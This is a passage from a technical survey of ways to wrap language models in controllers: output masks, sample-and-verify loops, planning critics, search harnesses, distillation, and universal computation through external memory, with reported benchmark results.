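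Every other problem in NL can be translated into a reachability problem, so if TC0 contained reachability, it would contain all of NL. Most complexity theorists believe TC0 doesn't contain all of NL, but nobody has proved this.

Banerjee and colleagues build on an earlier result that a TC0 circuit can reproduce a single step of any language model with a fixed number of layers, if the precision of the model's numbers grows only slowly with the input. A mask that permits only "yes" or "no" limits the model to a single step, so the masked model can solve only problems in TC0. It can't solve reachability on graphs of every size unless TC0 and NL are equal. The proof covers any rule with a finite list of permitted answers. Banerjee and colleagues leave open what happens when the list is infinite, as it is for most programming languages.

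A model that is allowed to write intermediate steps doesn't have this limit. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, there is a language model of fixed depth that imitates it by writing one step at a time. Training may not find the weights that do this, however. The theorem about masks is about handling graphs of all sizes, and a large enough network could still answer every question about six-point graphs in one step.

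The model loses this ability because it has no space to reason before it answers. A model that follows a request for a one-word answer has the same limit, even without a mask. Banerjee and colleagues therefore keep the mask but change the grammar, so that a valid output consists of free reasoning followed by an answer in the required form. They prompt the model to put formal expressions between << and >>. Their controller, CRANE, applies the mask when << appears and lifts it after >>, so the model writes freely elsewhere.

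They tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with letters or names in place of the numbers, so that the answer is a formula. One problem asks for the price of hiring a vehicle when some hours are free and the first paid hour has a special rate. With a mask throughout, the model wrote a valid but wrong formula. Without a mask, it reasoned first and found the right structure, but its formula included a function call that isn't in the grammar. With CRANE, the formula was valid and correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the nine models.

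| Model | No reasoning, no mask | Mask throughout | Reasoning, no mask | Reasoning, then masked formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The distilled Llama model gained the most over the best alternative, ten points. In the first two columns, where neither version was prompted to reason, the mask lowered the score of only one of the nine models, by one point. The models with a mask throughout did badly because they had no space to reason, and the mask itself was harmless or slightly useful.

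### The dispute over format restrictions

The argument about format began in 2024, when *Let Me Speak Freely?*, by Tam and colleagues, reported that models did worse when they had to reason inside JSON, a common notation for data in labelled fields, than when they reasoned in ordinary text. The paper concluded that format restrictions weaken a model's reasoning. Critics replied the same year that the comparison was unfair. Moving a task into JSON changes the prompt, which now asks for JSON, and may also add a mask that enforces the format.

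Nguyen and colleagues separated the two by running each prompt with and without the mask. Ten of their eleven open models, with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, solved the tasks, and in one arrangement the eleventh extracted the answers from the others' reasoning. The tasks were school and competition mathematics, and a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of four or eight names.

Asking for reasoning in JSON lowered accuracy. On the four-name puzzle, Gemma2-9B got 43.8% right when it reasoned inside a JSON field, and 56.6% when it reasoned in free text and wrote only the answer in JSON. The token mask was on in both cases, so it can't explain the gap. When the prompt stayed the same, adding the mask did not lower the average score of any model in the main comparisons. These results are good evidence that the format in the prompt caused most of the loss that Tam and colleagues had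 seen.

Some of the gains from masking come largely from making answers readable to the scoring program. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on school mathematics in JSON without a mask and 86.7% with one. The model could do the mathematics, but the program could read only 0.2% of its unmasked answers. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as a failure if the model had wrapped otherwise correct JSON in the marks that web pages use to display code, although much software accepts this. Qwen3.5-4B is a fairer test because the program could read 98.6% of its answers with or without a mask. Masking raised its score from 88.8% to 90.6%.

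The biggest gains came from what Nguyen and colleagues call validity constraints, which use facts about the answer as well as its format. In the puzzle with four names, the programmer specifies that the answer must have exactly four letters. With free reasoning followed by a JSON answer, this rule raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%, while a mask for the format alone left it at 53.6%. In one case the model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but then gave "oya" as the answer. The length rule kept the model from stopping after three letters but left the choice of letters to it, and it wrote "oyaa".

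A mask on the reasoning itself has no such guarantee. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on the mathematics tasks, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the competition problems by 6.6 points.

A small calculation shows how the two proofs are consistent. Suppose we ask a model whether F can be reached from A, and the correct answer is "yes". With probability 0.90 the model starts to reason, and it then reaches the correct answer 80% of the time. Otherwise it answers immediately, with probability 0.05 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no". Its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.05 = 77%. A mask that allows only "yes" and "no" raises the probability of an immediate "yes" from 0.05 to 0.50, as the formula implies, but accuracy falls to 50% because the model can no longer reason first.

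The proof by Nguyen and colleagues compares answers that come after the same reasoning. In this example, it compares answers given without any reasoning, and among those the mask makes the correct answer ten times as likely. But the mask also rules out the 72% of runs in which the model would have reasoned its way to the correct answer, and the proof by Banerjee and colleagues concerns those runs. If the mask starts only after the model has finished reasoning, it can't lower the chance of a correct answer, provided the mask allows that answer.

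### When the mask forbids correct answers

Ensuring that the mask allows the correct answer is easy when the answer is a number, but much harder for program code, where a task has many correct solutions and a mask may accept only some of them.

Mündler and colleagues tested their TypeScript mask on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with automatic tests, using six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. When the models wrote programs from a description, the mask reduced the number that failed to compile by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. The share that passed the tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% on average. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, it rose from 29.1% to 30.2%.

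Because their test doesn't cover the whole of TypeScript, they kept every program that compiled without the mask and used the mask only to rewrite those that failed. These numbers therefore don't show whether the mask would have spoiled programs that were already good. A second attempt without the mask might also have rescued some of the failures, but another of their experiments suggests that the mask accounted for much of the improvement. They asked Gemma 2 2B to repair 292 HumanEval programs that didn't compile, and gave it the compiler's error messages. After one attempt, 194 programs still failed to compile without the mask, compared with 103 with it.

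In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the same mask from the first token of every program. They generated about 100,000 programs with the same six models and got the opposite result. The unmasked models passed the tests more often in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. Qwen2.5-32B passed on 82.3% of its HumanEval attempts without the mask and 72.3% with it.

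They trace the loss to valid programs that the mask rejects. In one task, a model would have called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript permits but the mask does not. After the model wrote "is", the mask blocked that name and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number, so the program compiled but was wrong. In other runs, the model repeated the same text until it hit the time or length limit. Of 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without a mask, the mask's test would have rejected 982, or 23%.

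Biagiola and colleagues then trained two of the models to write programs that the mask accepts. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's HumanEval score with the mask to 77.6%, but the retrained model still scored higher without it, at 82.0%.

The alternative is to write a mask that allows everything valid. This is feasible for TOML, a configuration file format whose grammar is small enough to write out in full. A complete TOML mask raised the share of exactly correct files from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma-2-2B, above the 41.3% that the much larger Qwen2.5-32B reached with the same mask. It made no difference to an 80-billion-parameter model, which almost never made syntax errors and stayed at 62.5%. A complete mask can thus make up for a small model's weakness in syntax, but it may not help a stronger model that already gets the syntax right.

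In the final test, the only change to the grammar was a ban on the optional space before an equals sign, which a file can omit without changing its data. Qwen2.5-32B's score barely fell, but Gemma-2-2B's dropped from 48.1% to 28.6%. The 80-billion-parameter model's dropped from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. A rule that still allows all the same content can therefore make a model fail if it forbids the way the model usually writes.

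Banning words can also leave the content of a model's output largely intact. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that allowed only a short list of substitutes for those words, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B still expressed the right verdict for 83.4% of the reviews, compared with 92.6% when it could use the original words. The task was easier because the mask supplied the substitutes. Even so, a model that can't use a word will probably express much the same meaning with the words that remain.

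## Sampling many answers and keeping those that pass a check

A controller that selects among answers can check each one after the model has finished writing it, whereas a mask has to act while the model is still writing. In the simplest method, *generate-and-test*, the controller draws a sample from the model, runs a verifier on it, and repeats until the verifier accepts a sample or the budget runs out.

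### Making a rare success reliable

The formula given earlier for the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, shows how much selection can achieve. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of every 50 attempts, so p = 0.02. The chance that 100 samples all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. With a verifier that accepts correct answers and nothing else, a system that draws 100 samples therefore solves the problem in about 87% of runs, compared with 2% for the model alone.

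Selection can make a rare success reliable, but it can't find an answer that the model never produces, however many samples are drawn. If each sample has a one in a billion chance of being correct, a thousand samples will contain a correct answer about once in a million runs.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured both effects with up to 10,000 samples per problem. They define *coverage* as the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Eight models of the older Pythia family solved none of the problems in 10,000 samples, so even a perfect verifier would have had no correct answer to select.

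Sampling a weaker model several times was sometimes cheaper than using a better model once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. With 250 attempts per issue, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 56%, up from 15.9% with one attempt and above the 43% that was then the single-attempt record. But Brown and colleagues counted an issue as solved if any attempt passed the tests used for scoring, which makes those tests a perfect verifier by definition, and a programmer with a new bug has no such tests.

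The formula applies to individual problems and can mislead when p is an average across many. Llama-3-8B solves problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, 27% of the time on average. If p were 0.27 for every problem, ten samples would give 96% coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports actual coverage of 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems tested and extra attempts at the easy ones do not raise coverage.

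### Wrong answers that pass the check

With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B produces at least one correct answer for 98.4% of MATH problems, but a method is still needed to pick it out. Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised the accuracy of the best of these methods only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

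A simple calculation shows how a verifier's mistakes limit the system. Suppose that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. With p = 0.02, a thousand samples contain on average 20 correct answers and 980 wrong ones. If f = 0.05, the verifier accepts all 20 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct with probability 20/69, or about 29%. In general, the probability is

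p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. Taking more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept something, but it doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. Iyengar proves that if the controller picks at random among the accepted answers, the success rate after N samples is the probability from the formula multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts any one sample (here 6.9%).

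| Samples | Success with a perfect verifier | Success with f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 29% |

If 2% of a model's answers are correct (p = 0.02), the verifier can accept only about one in every 440 wrong answers if 90% of the accepted answers are to be correct. If 30% of the model's answers are correct (p = 0.30), the original verifier, which accepts 5% of wrong answers (f = 0.05), is enough to make just under 90% of accepted answers correct.

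A verifier can also reject correct answers. If it never accepts wrong ones, this only adds time, because the controller can keep sampling. If it sometimes accepts wrong answers, rejecting correct ones also lowers the ceiling. In the example, rejecting half of the correct answers would lower the ceiling from 29% to 17%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how far resampling can raise accuracy on programming problems. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier, then judged which programs were correct with the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the extended tests. In many cases, a weak model's accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of samples would have let the weak model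 match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

They suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs. The formula predicts the same pattern even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often, because a weak model writes few correct programs to offset the wrong ones. Iyengar used their data to measure f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. But stronger models also write far fewer wrong programs. If a model with f = 0.31 were right 90% of the time, 97% of its accepted programs would still be correct.

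Accepting a wrong program can be worse than having none. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct accepted program and subtracted a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of four points, all four models they compared scored best with five or fewer attempts, even though the score did not count the computation used. At that penalty, accepting a program raises the expected score only if the program is more than 80% likely to be correct.

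There is a best number of samples because problems differ in difficulty, even though for any one problem the hundredth sample is as likely to be correct as the first. Suppose that the chance of a correct sample is p = 0.5 for half of the problems and p = 0.001 for the rest, and that the verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate of f = 0.05. Accepted answers are then correct 95% of the time on the easy problems and 2% of the time on the hard ones. The verifier accepts something for nearly every easy problem within a few attempts, so an answer that first passes on the fiftieth attempt almost certainly belongs to a hard problem and is probably wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked accepted answers, they found a higher share of wrong ones for problems that had needed more samples, and language-model judges underestimated this effect.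 A controller can therefore place less trust in an answer that passes after a long run of failures.

### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. If nine judges each accepted a wrong answer 20% of the time, independently of one another, a majority would accept it only about 2% of the time. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, instead of one call raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science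 questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call did, and success with 64 samples per question rose by 4.8 points.

Similarly, adding more tests may not help when the tests rest on a mistaken idea of the task, because they approve programs that rest on the same idea. *Verification Trap* (2026) studies programming tasks that contain a false premise, where the verifier writes its own tests. It reports that, with 64 candidate programs per task, going from 5 tests to 30 barely changed how often the selection went wrong on HumanEval+ and reduced it only modestly on MBPP.

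With only one sample, a filter can't raise the number of correct answers. Iyengar describes a coding agent that fixed 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software issues, on its first attempt. When a language model scored the patches and the controller kept only those scoring at least 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%. The screen had thrown out almost a quarter of the correct patches, and there were no other attempts to replace them. Somebody who prefers no patch to a bad one might still want this more cautious system.

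### Models that propose and critics that check

Automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, has long had sound verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to combine them with language models. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model generates a candidate plan, and outside programs called critics examine it. If a critic finds a problem, the controller describes the problem in a new prompt and the model tries again. *Hard* critics check correctness, for example whether each action is possible when the plan calls for it. *Soft* critics assess qualities such as style and may themselves be language models. The system can return a plan once all the hard critics accept it.

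The hard critics make the system sound, so every plan it returns is valid, whichever model wrote it. The system's *completeness*, its ability to find a plan whenever one exists, depends on the model, because the critics can accept only what the model proposes. The guarantee of validity also holds only if the critics' description of the world is accurate. If the list of edges includes a road that closed yesterday, the verifier will accept a route that the delivery robot can't take.

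The framework grew out of poor results with the models of 2023. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported that about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked on average across several standard domains. In Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of three to five blocks, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the problems when the prompt included one worked example. It solved 4.3% when the researchers gave the actions and objects in the same problems misleading names. They then added VAL, a program that checks plans against a formal description of the domain, and returned its error messages to the model. Within 15 rounds, GPT-4's success rate rose to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. It reached only about 10% in the disguised Blocksworld, which Kambhampati and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty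 in producing plausible candidates.

Newer models plan far better without critics. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of more than 1,000 steps. They gave the models no tools or feedback, and have since updated the study with newer models.

| Planner | Standard names | Random names |
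|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The claim in the title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper no longer fits the best models. Their argument for critics is better supported, because Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 standard tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to find out which plans were valid. Conventional planners also typically solve these tasks within seconds on one ordinary processor, using a tiny fraction of the energy that the models use. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still describes the models' planning abilities as contested.

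How much an external pipeline helps now depends on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with a pipeline built around PDDL, the formal language that planning researchers use to write problems. On four easier sets of tasks, the pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6%. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than in the pipeline, where it solved every task in three of the four sets. Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without the pipeline. The pipeline does more than criticise plans, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of a critic.

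### What a rejection tells the model

In plain generate-and-test, every sample comes from the same prompt, so each has the same probability p of passing the check. Adding a rejection message to the prompt changes the probabilities for the next sample. The controller then gives the model information as well as filtering its output.

A program guessing a three-digit code may need 1,000 attempts if the verifier answers only "right" or "wrong". If the verifier also reports which digits are in the right place, ten attempts are always enough. The program tries 000, 111 and so on up to 888, notes which positions match, fills any that never matched with a 9, and enters the code. The program started with no information about the code, so all of that information came from the verifier.

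The critics that Kambhampati and colleagues describe give feedback ranging from "try again" to a list of errors to a suggested replacement for part of the plan. For the path A→C→D→F, the three versions might be "invalid", "no arrow leads from C to D" and "go through B". The third reveals the solution. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of this loop, partly because of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Someone who keeps correcting a model until the plan works may be doing the planning, and so may a program that gives detailed hints. Such hints don't weaken the guarantee, but they mean that the whole system deserves credit for the plan, not just the model.

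Feedback and repetition usually come together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in a loop with sound verifiers. The fourth column below, calculated from the second and third, shows the most that independent retries without feedback could be expected to achieve. They would reach that maximum if all problems in a set were equally hard. As with MATH, differences in difficulty would lower the expected result.

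| Problem set | One answer | Rounds | Retries without feedback, at most | Measured with verifier and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, long plans | 23.65% | 7 | 85% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 7 | 61% | 43.6% |
| Graph colouring | 64% | 10 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 10 | 65% | 65% |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | 4 | 15% | 15.5% |

Only the Blocksworld result is clearly beyond what retries could explain, so the messages probably helped there. In Sokoban and graph colouring, retries alone could account for the whole gain. The two travel results are close to the limit of what retries could explain, which would be surprising without feedback if the problems differ much in difficulty, but they don't settle whether the messages helped. Valmeekam and colleagues say they can't know how the model uses the criticism. More recent evidence is also mixed. In *Governance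 Records as Supervision* (2026), specific error messages rescued a nearly correct plan only occasionally.

A sound verifier can make a cheap model competitive with a stronger one. In the same experiments, o1-mini solved 94% of a set of calendar-scheduling problems for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, solved 97% for $2.48 with up to 50 rounds of checking.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring problems when it criticised its own solutions than when it received no criticism, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Feedback from an imperfect verifier can also help a model pass the check with a wrong program. If the feedback names the failed test, it reveals what the test checks, and the model can then either fix the program or fit it to that one test. Fixing the program raises p and fitting it to the test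 raises f, so the ceiling can move either way.

### Where a cheap, sound check exists

Checking takes little compute and is sound when an answer contains its own evidence and a program can go through it step by step. Examples include paths, formal plans, graph colourings and proofs in a formal language such as Lean. Stroebl and colleagues surveyed 20 papers that use verifiers, and the only sound verifiers among them were proof checkers for mathematics. They class the critics that Kambhampati's group used for travel planning as imperfect. Those critics can add up a budget exactly, but some represent common-sense requirements, such as a varied choice of attractions.

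Program code is an intermediate case because tests are easy to run but cover only the inputs that somebody thought of. In one task that Stroebl and colleagues examined, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly turned fractions into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Open-ended questions, summaries and essays usually have no sound check, for reasons explained in a later section, so the controller has to rely on a judge, and somebody needs to measure how often that judge is wrong. Iyengar estimates this from a small set of answers that people have already marked, and uses the estimate to decide how many samples and judge calls to use. Across several kinds of task, the best version of this method came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. When there are no marked answers, *FUSE* (2026)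 provides a way to combine several imperfect verifiers.

For some yes-or-no questions, only a yes is easy to check. A path from A to F proves that F is reachable, but no single path can prove that F is unreachable. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. A sound critic would reject all 54 plans, and the loop would continue until its budget ran out. We still wouldn't know whether a problem was impossible or the model had failed to find a valid plan.

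## Combining many calls with memory, decomposition and search

A controller that stores a record of where it has searched between calls can show that F is unreachable from A once there is nowhere left to search. A verifier for proposed paths can't show this.

### Searching the graph one arrow at a time

Suppose the model can only answer whether there is an arrow from u to v. The controller keeps a *visited set* of every point reached so far and a *frontier* of the points reached in the latest round. Both start with only A. In each round, the controller asks about every possible arrow from a frontier point to an unvisited point. Each point that gets a "yes" joins the visited set and the next frontier. The loop stops when the frontier is empty. This procedure is called *breadth-first search*.

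| Round | Frontier | Unvisited | Questions | Arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E, F | 5 | A→B, A→C |
| 2 | B, C | D, E, F | 6 | B→D, C→E |
| 3 | D, E | F | 2 | D→F |

After 13 questions, F is in the visited set, so it is reachable. Without the arrow from D to F, both answers in the third round would be "no". The frontier would then be empty and F would not be in the visited set, so the controller could report that F is unreachable.

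The search works on every finite graph because, after k rounds, the visited set contains exactly the points within k arrows of A. It takes at most N² calls on a graph with N points. Gai and colleagues point out that the controller has to store only a few counters and three yes-or-no marks for each point (visited, on the frontier, on the next frontier), which makes 18 marks for six points.

This assumes that the model is always right about single arrows. If it is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, all 13 answers are correct in 88% of runs. A graph of 1,000 points can require up to a million questions, so some errors are practically certain. Plain breadth-first search has no protection against wrong answers, so a wrong "no" can hide the only path to F, and a wrong "yes" can make the search report a path that doesn't exist.

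### What a short chain of thought cannot do

Gai and colleagues turned this example into a theorem with two parts. The first is that a loop around a component that only looks up one arrow per call can decide reachability, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of N. Looking up one arrow is a problem in AC0, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with only AND, OR and NOT gates. AC0 is even weaker than TC0, which also has threshold gates.

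In the second part, the model has no loop. It has a fixed number of layers and can write a chain of thought whose length grows at most logarithmically with the input's length. No such model can decide reachability on all graphs unless TC0 contains all of NL, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The proof that a short chain doesn't help works by counting the possible chains. It takes 36 bits to describe the arrows of a six-point graph, one for each ordered pair of points. A chain of logarithmic length might then have six symbols, and if each symbol can take two values, there are 64 possible chains. A circuit can check all 64 at once instead of writing one chain symbol by symbol. It has a separate checker for each chain and accepts if any of the chains is valid and ends in "yes". This adds only two layers, however large the graph is. The number of chains, and so the size of the circuit,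 grows as a fixed power of the input's length. A model with a short chain therefore can't do anything that a TC0 circuit can't.

The result is about growth rates, so it implies little about any particular size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the fixed power in this argument is about 15 or more, and nobody could build the circuit. The argument also fails for longer chains. If the chain for the six-point graph had 36 two-valued symbols, there would be about 69 billion possible chains, and doubling the input length would square that number.

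This leaves two ways around the theorem. A model with a long enough chain of thought can write out the search itself, including the frontier and the visited set. Gai and colleagues say their proof doesn't establish how long the chain has to be. For a graph of 1,000 points, the logarithm of the input's length is only about 20, while current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. A network can also decide reachability if its number of layers grows with the input, according to a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that Gai and colleagues cite. The theorem therefore shows that a loop can do more than a fixed network with little room to reason, but not that it can do more than any language model.

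They also cite a result that, assuming another standard conjecture, one long chain of thought can solve a connectivity problem for undirected graphs where a majority vote over many short chains can't. In such cases, more independent calls can't replace calls that build on earlier results.

### Training a model to do without its harness

The training experiments by Gai and colleagues test whether a real network can learn to do what its harness does on problems of ordinary size, which the theorem doesn't establish. The experiments are a form of *distillation*. Gai and colleagues call the model inside its harness the teacher. The student is the network that learns from the teacher's records and then works alone.

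One task was to write Dyck strings, in which every opening bracket is closed by a bracket of the same kind in the right order. For example, "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. The strings had 64 brackets of four kinds. The other task was Sokoban on a five-by-five grid with one box and up to three walls. Each task had a familiar version and a shifted one, which made rare kinds of bracket common in the first task and long solutions common in Sokoban.

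They used two main harnesses. The first can take back a step after estimating how likely the model is to finish correctly from the old position and from the new one. If the step lowers that chance from 0.8 to 0.2, the harness withdraws it with probability 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. The second harness is a version of A* search, a standard method for finding short paths. It keeps a queue of positions and always continues from the one with the lowest total of moves made and estimated distance to the goal. At each position it considers only the two moves the model ranks highest. This teacher solved 99% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles and 98% of the shifted ones.

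Student models the same size as the teacher did worse than the original model without a harness if they started from random weights, and stayed near its level if they started from the original model's weights.

The effect of student size depended on the harness. With the backtracking harness on Sokoban, the largest students outperformed the teacher on both familiar and shifted puzzles. With A* search, the gap shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as student size increased, but no student closed it.

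The simpler harness, which deletes the last four brackets whenever a verifier detects an error, was easier to learn. But the original model already got 94.7% of familiar strings right, which left little room for improvement. A student that did its own deleting got 97.0%, and the teacher with a perfect verifier got 99.6%. The shifted strings are a better test, and on those the original model scored 65.0%, the same student 67.7% and the teacher 87.3%.

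The teachers have advantages in these comparisons that are unrelated to network size. One version of the backtracking harness estimates each chance of success by having the model finish the attempt 1,000 times. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the harness draws 16 candidates for each step, and a verifier that has the correct solution picks a correct one. A student working alone has neither the extra computation nor the verifier's information. On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a network matched the harness only when its training examples included at least 19 of those steps.

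The experiment on competition mathematics is closer to how people use harnesses, and it involves no verifier. In the Branching harness, the model writes several solutions independently. The harness then shows them to the model in groups, and the model writes a new solution from each group, repeating until one solution is left. The largest tree used 85 calls, 64 for first attempts and 21 for merging. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from about 31% for a single attempt to 43.6%. The same-sized student reached about 36% in a single attempt, keeping roughly two fifths of that gain.

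The student recovered most of the teacher's gain on small trees, but its performance collapsed when the tree had three levels of merging. Training more of the same model's weights made little difference. The 4-billion-parameter student's success fits the idea that a harness makes up for a lack of size, but it doesn't establish that the student learned to do what the harness does, because a larger model is usually better at mathematics to begin with.

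The same harness did little for QED-Nano, a stronger model that also has 4 billion parameters but was trained specifically to write olympiad proofs. Its developers report that a harness with many calls raises its score on one set of proofs from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens. Gai and colleagues tested QED-Nano on 300 problems of medium difficulty, and none of the small Branching trees, with five to seven calls, gave a clear improvement over a single attempt. Each problem ran only once, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. A tree with 40 calls did give a clear improvement, but a full record of such a run is about 1.4 million tokens long and the context window holds 262,000, so they trained no student.

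These records may also be too long for a network to write out in full, even if it could in principle carry out every step of the harness's work.

### External memory and universal computation

A model that always picks the most probable token and reads a limited amount of text can respond in only finitely many ways. Computer scientists call such a system a finite automaton, and there are problems that no finite automaton can solve for inputs of every length. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) proved that an external memory removes this limit for one existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, without changing its weights.

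The proof uses a Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule determines what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next, based on the current state and the symbol just read. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other whose description is on its tape. Schuurmans chose a universal machine with only 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

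In his system the tape is a table in ordinary computer memory, and each of the 15 states is a stored prompt. The controller repeats this cycle:

1. It fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol from the current cell.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes a short line of instructions.
3. The controller extracts the instructions, changes the cell, moves the head and selects the next prompt.

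In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol as it is and moves right. It then goes to state B if the symbol was 0 and stays in A if it was 1. The prompt for state A contains both instructions and a condition that determines which one applies, and the model has to copy out the right one.

Only 29 different prompts can occur, because one of the states ignores the symbol. Schuurmans ran all 29 and found the right output each time. Since the model was set to give the same output whenever it received the same prompt, this check covers computations of any length. But the behaviour was brittle. Other models failed, and conditions with an explicit "otherwise" gave unreliable results, so he had to write them in a simpler form.

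The whole system can run any algorithm, but the model does little of the work. At each step it outputs one of at most two strings that Schuurmans had already written. A table with 30 entries would do the same job, since a Turing machine's rules are a table of this kind. Schuurmans restricted the rest of the controller to very simple text processing so that it could not be universal on its own, but the unlimited memory is still outside the model, and a person wrote the program.

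Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini acknowledge in a follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), that the text processing in the earlier system did part of the computing. They removed both this processing and the separate memory. In the new system, the text the model has already written serves as the memory. The model sees a two-symbol window of a long sequence. The controller appends the model's response to the end of the sequence, and the window moves forward by one symbol. After a full pass, the model is reading its own earlier output.

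This arrangement is a *Lag system*, a model of computation from the 1960s. Schuurmans and colleagues translated the 15-state machine into a Lag system with 2,027 rules. They wrote a single prompt containing all the rules and checked that Gemini 1.5 Pro applied each one correctly. Sixteen of the rules produce two symbols instead of one, which lets the sequence grow. Without them, the system could use only as much memory as its input occupies and would not be universal.

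The simulation is extremely slow. On a sequence of ten symbols, moving the simulated head one cell to the left takes 20 calls to the model, and moving it one cell to the right takes 840. On a sequence of 100 symbols, a move to the right takes about 980,000 calls.

Whether the model in this system is unaided, as Schuurmans and colleagues describe it, depends on where one draws the boundary. The loop does more than append each token to the text that the model has just read. It stores a sequence of unlimited length, gives the model two symbols from it at a time and puts the rules before them on every call. Under the definitions used here, the loop is a controller, although a very simple one.

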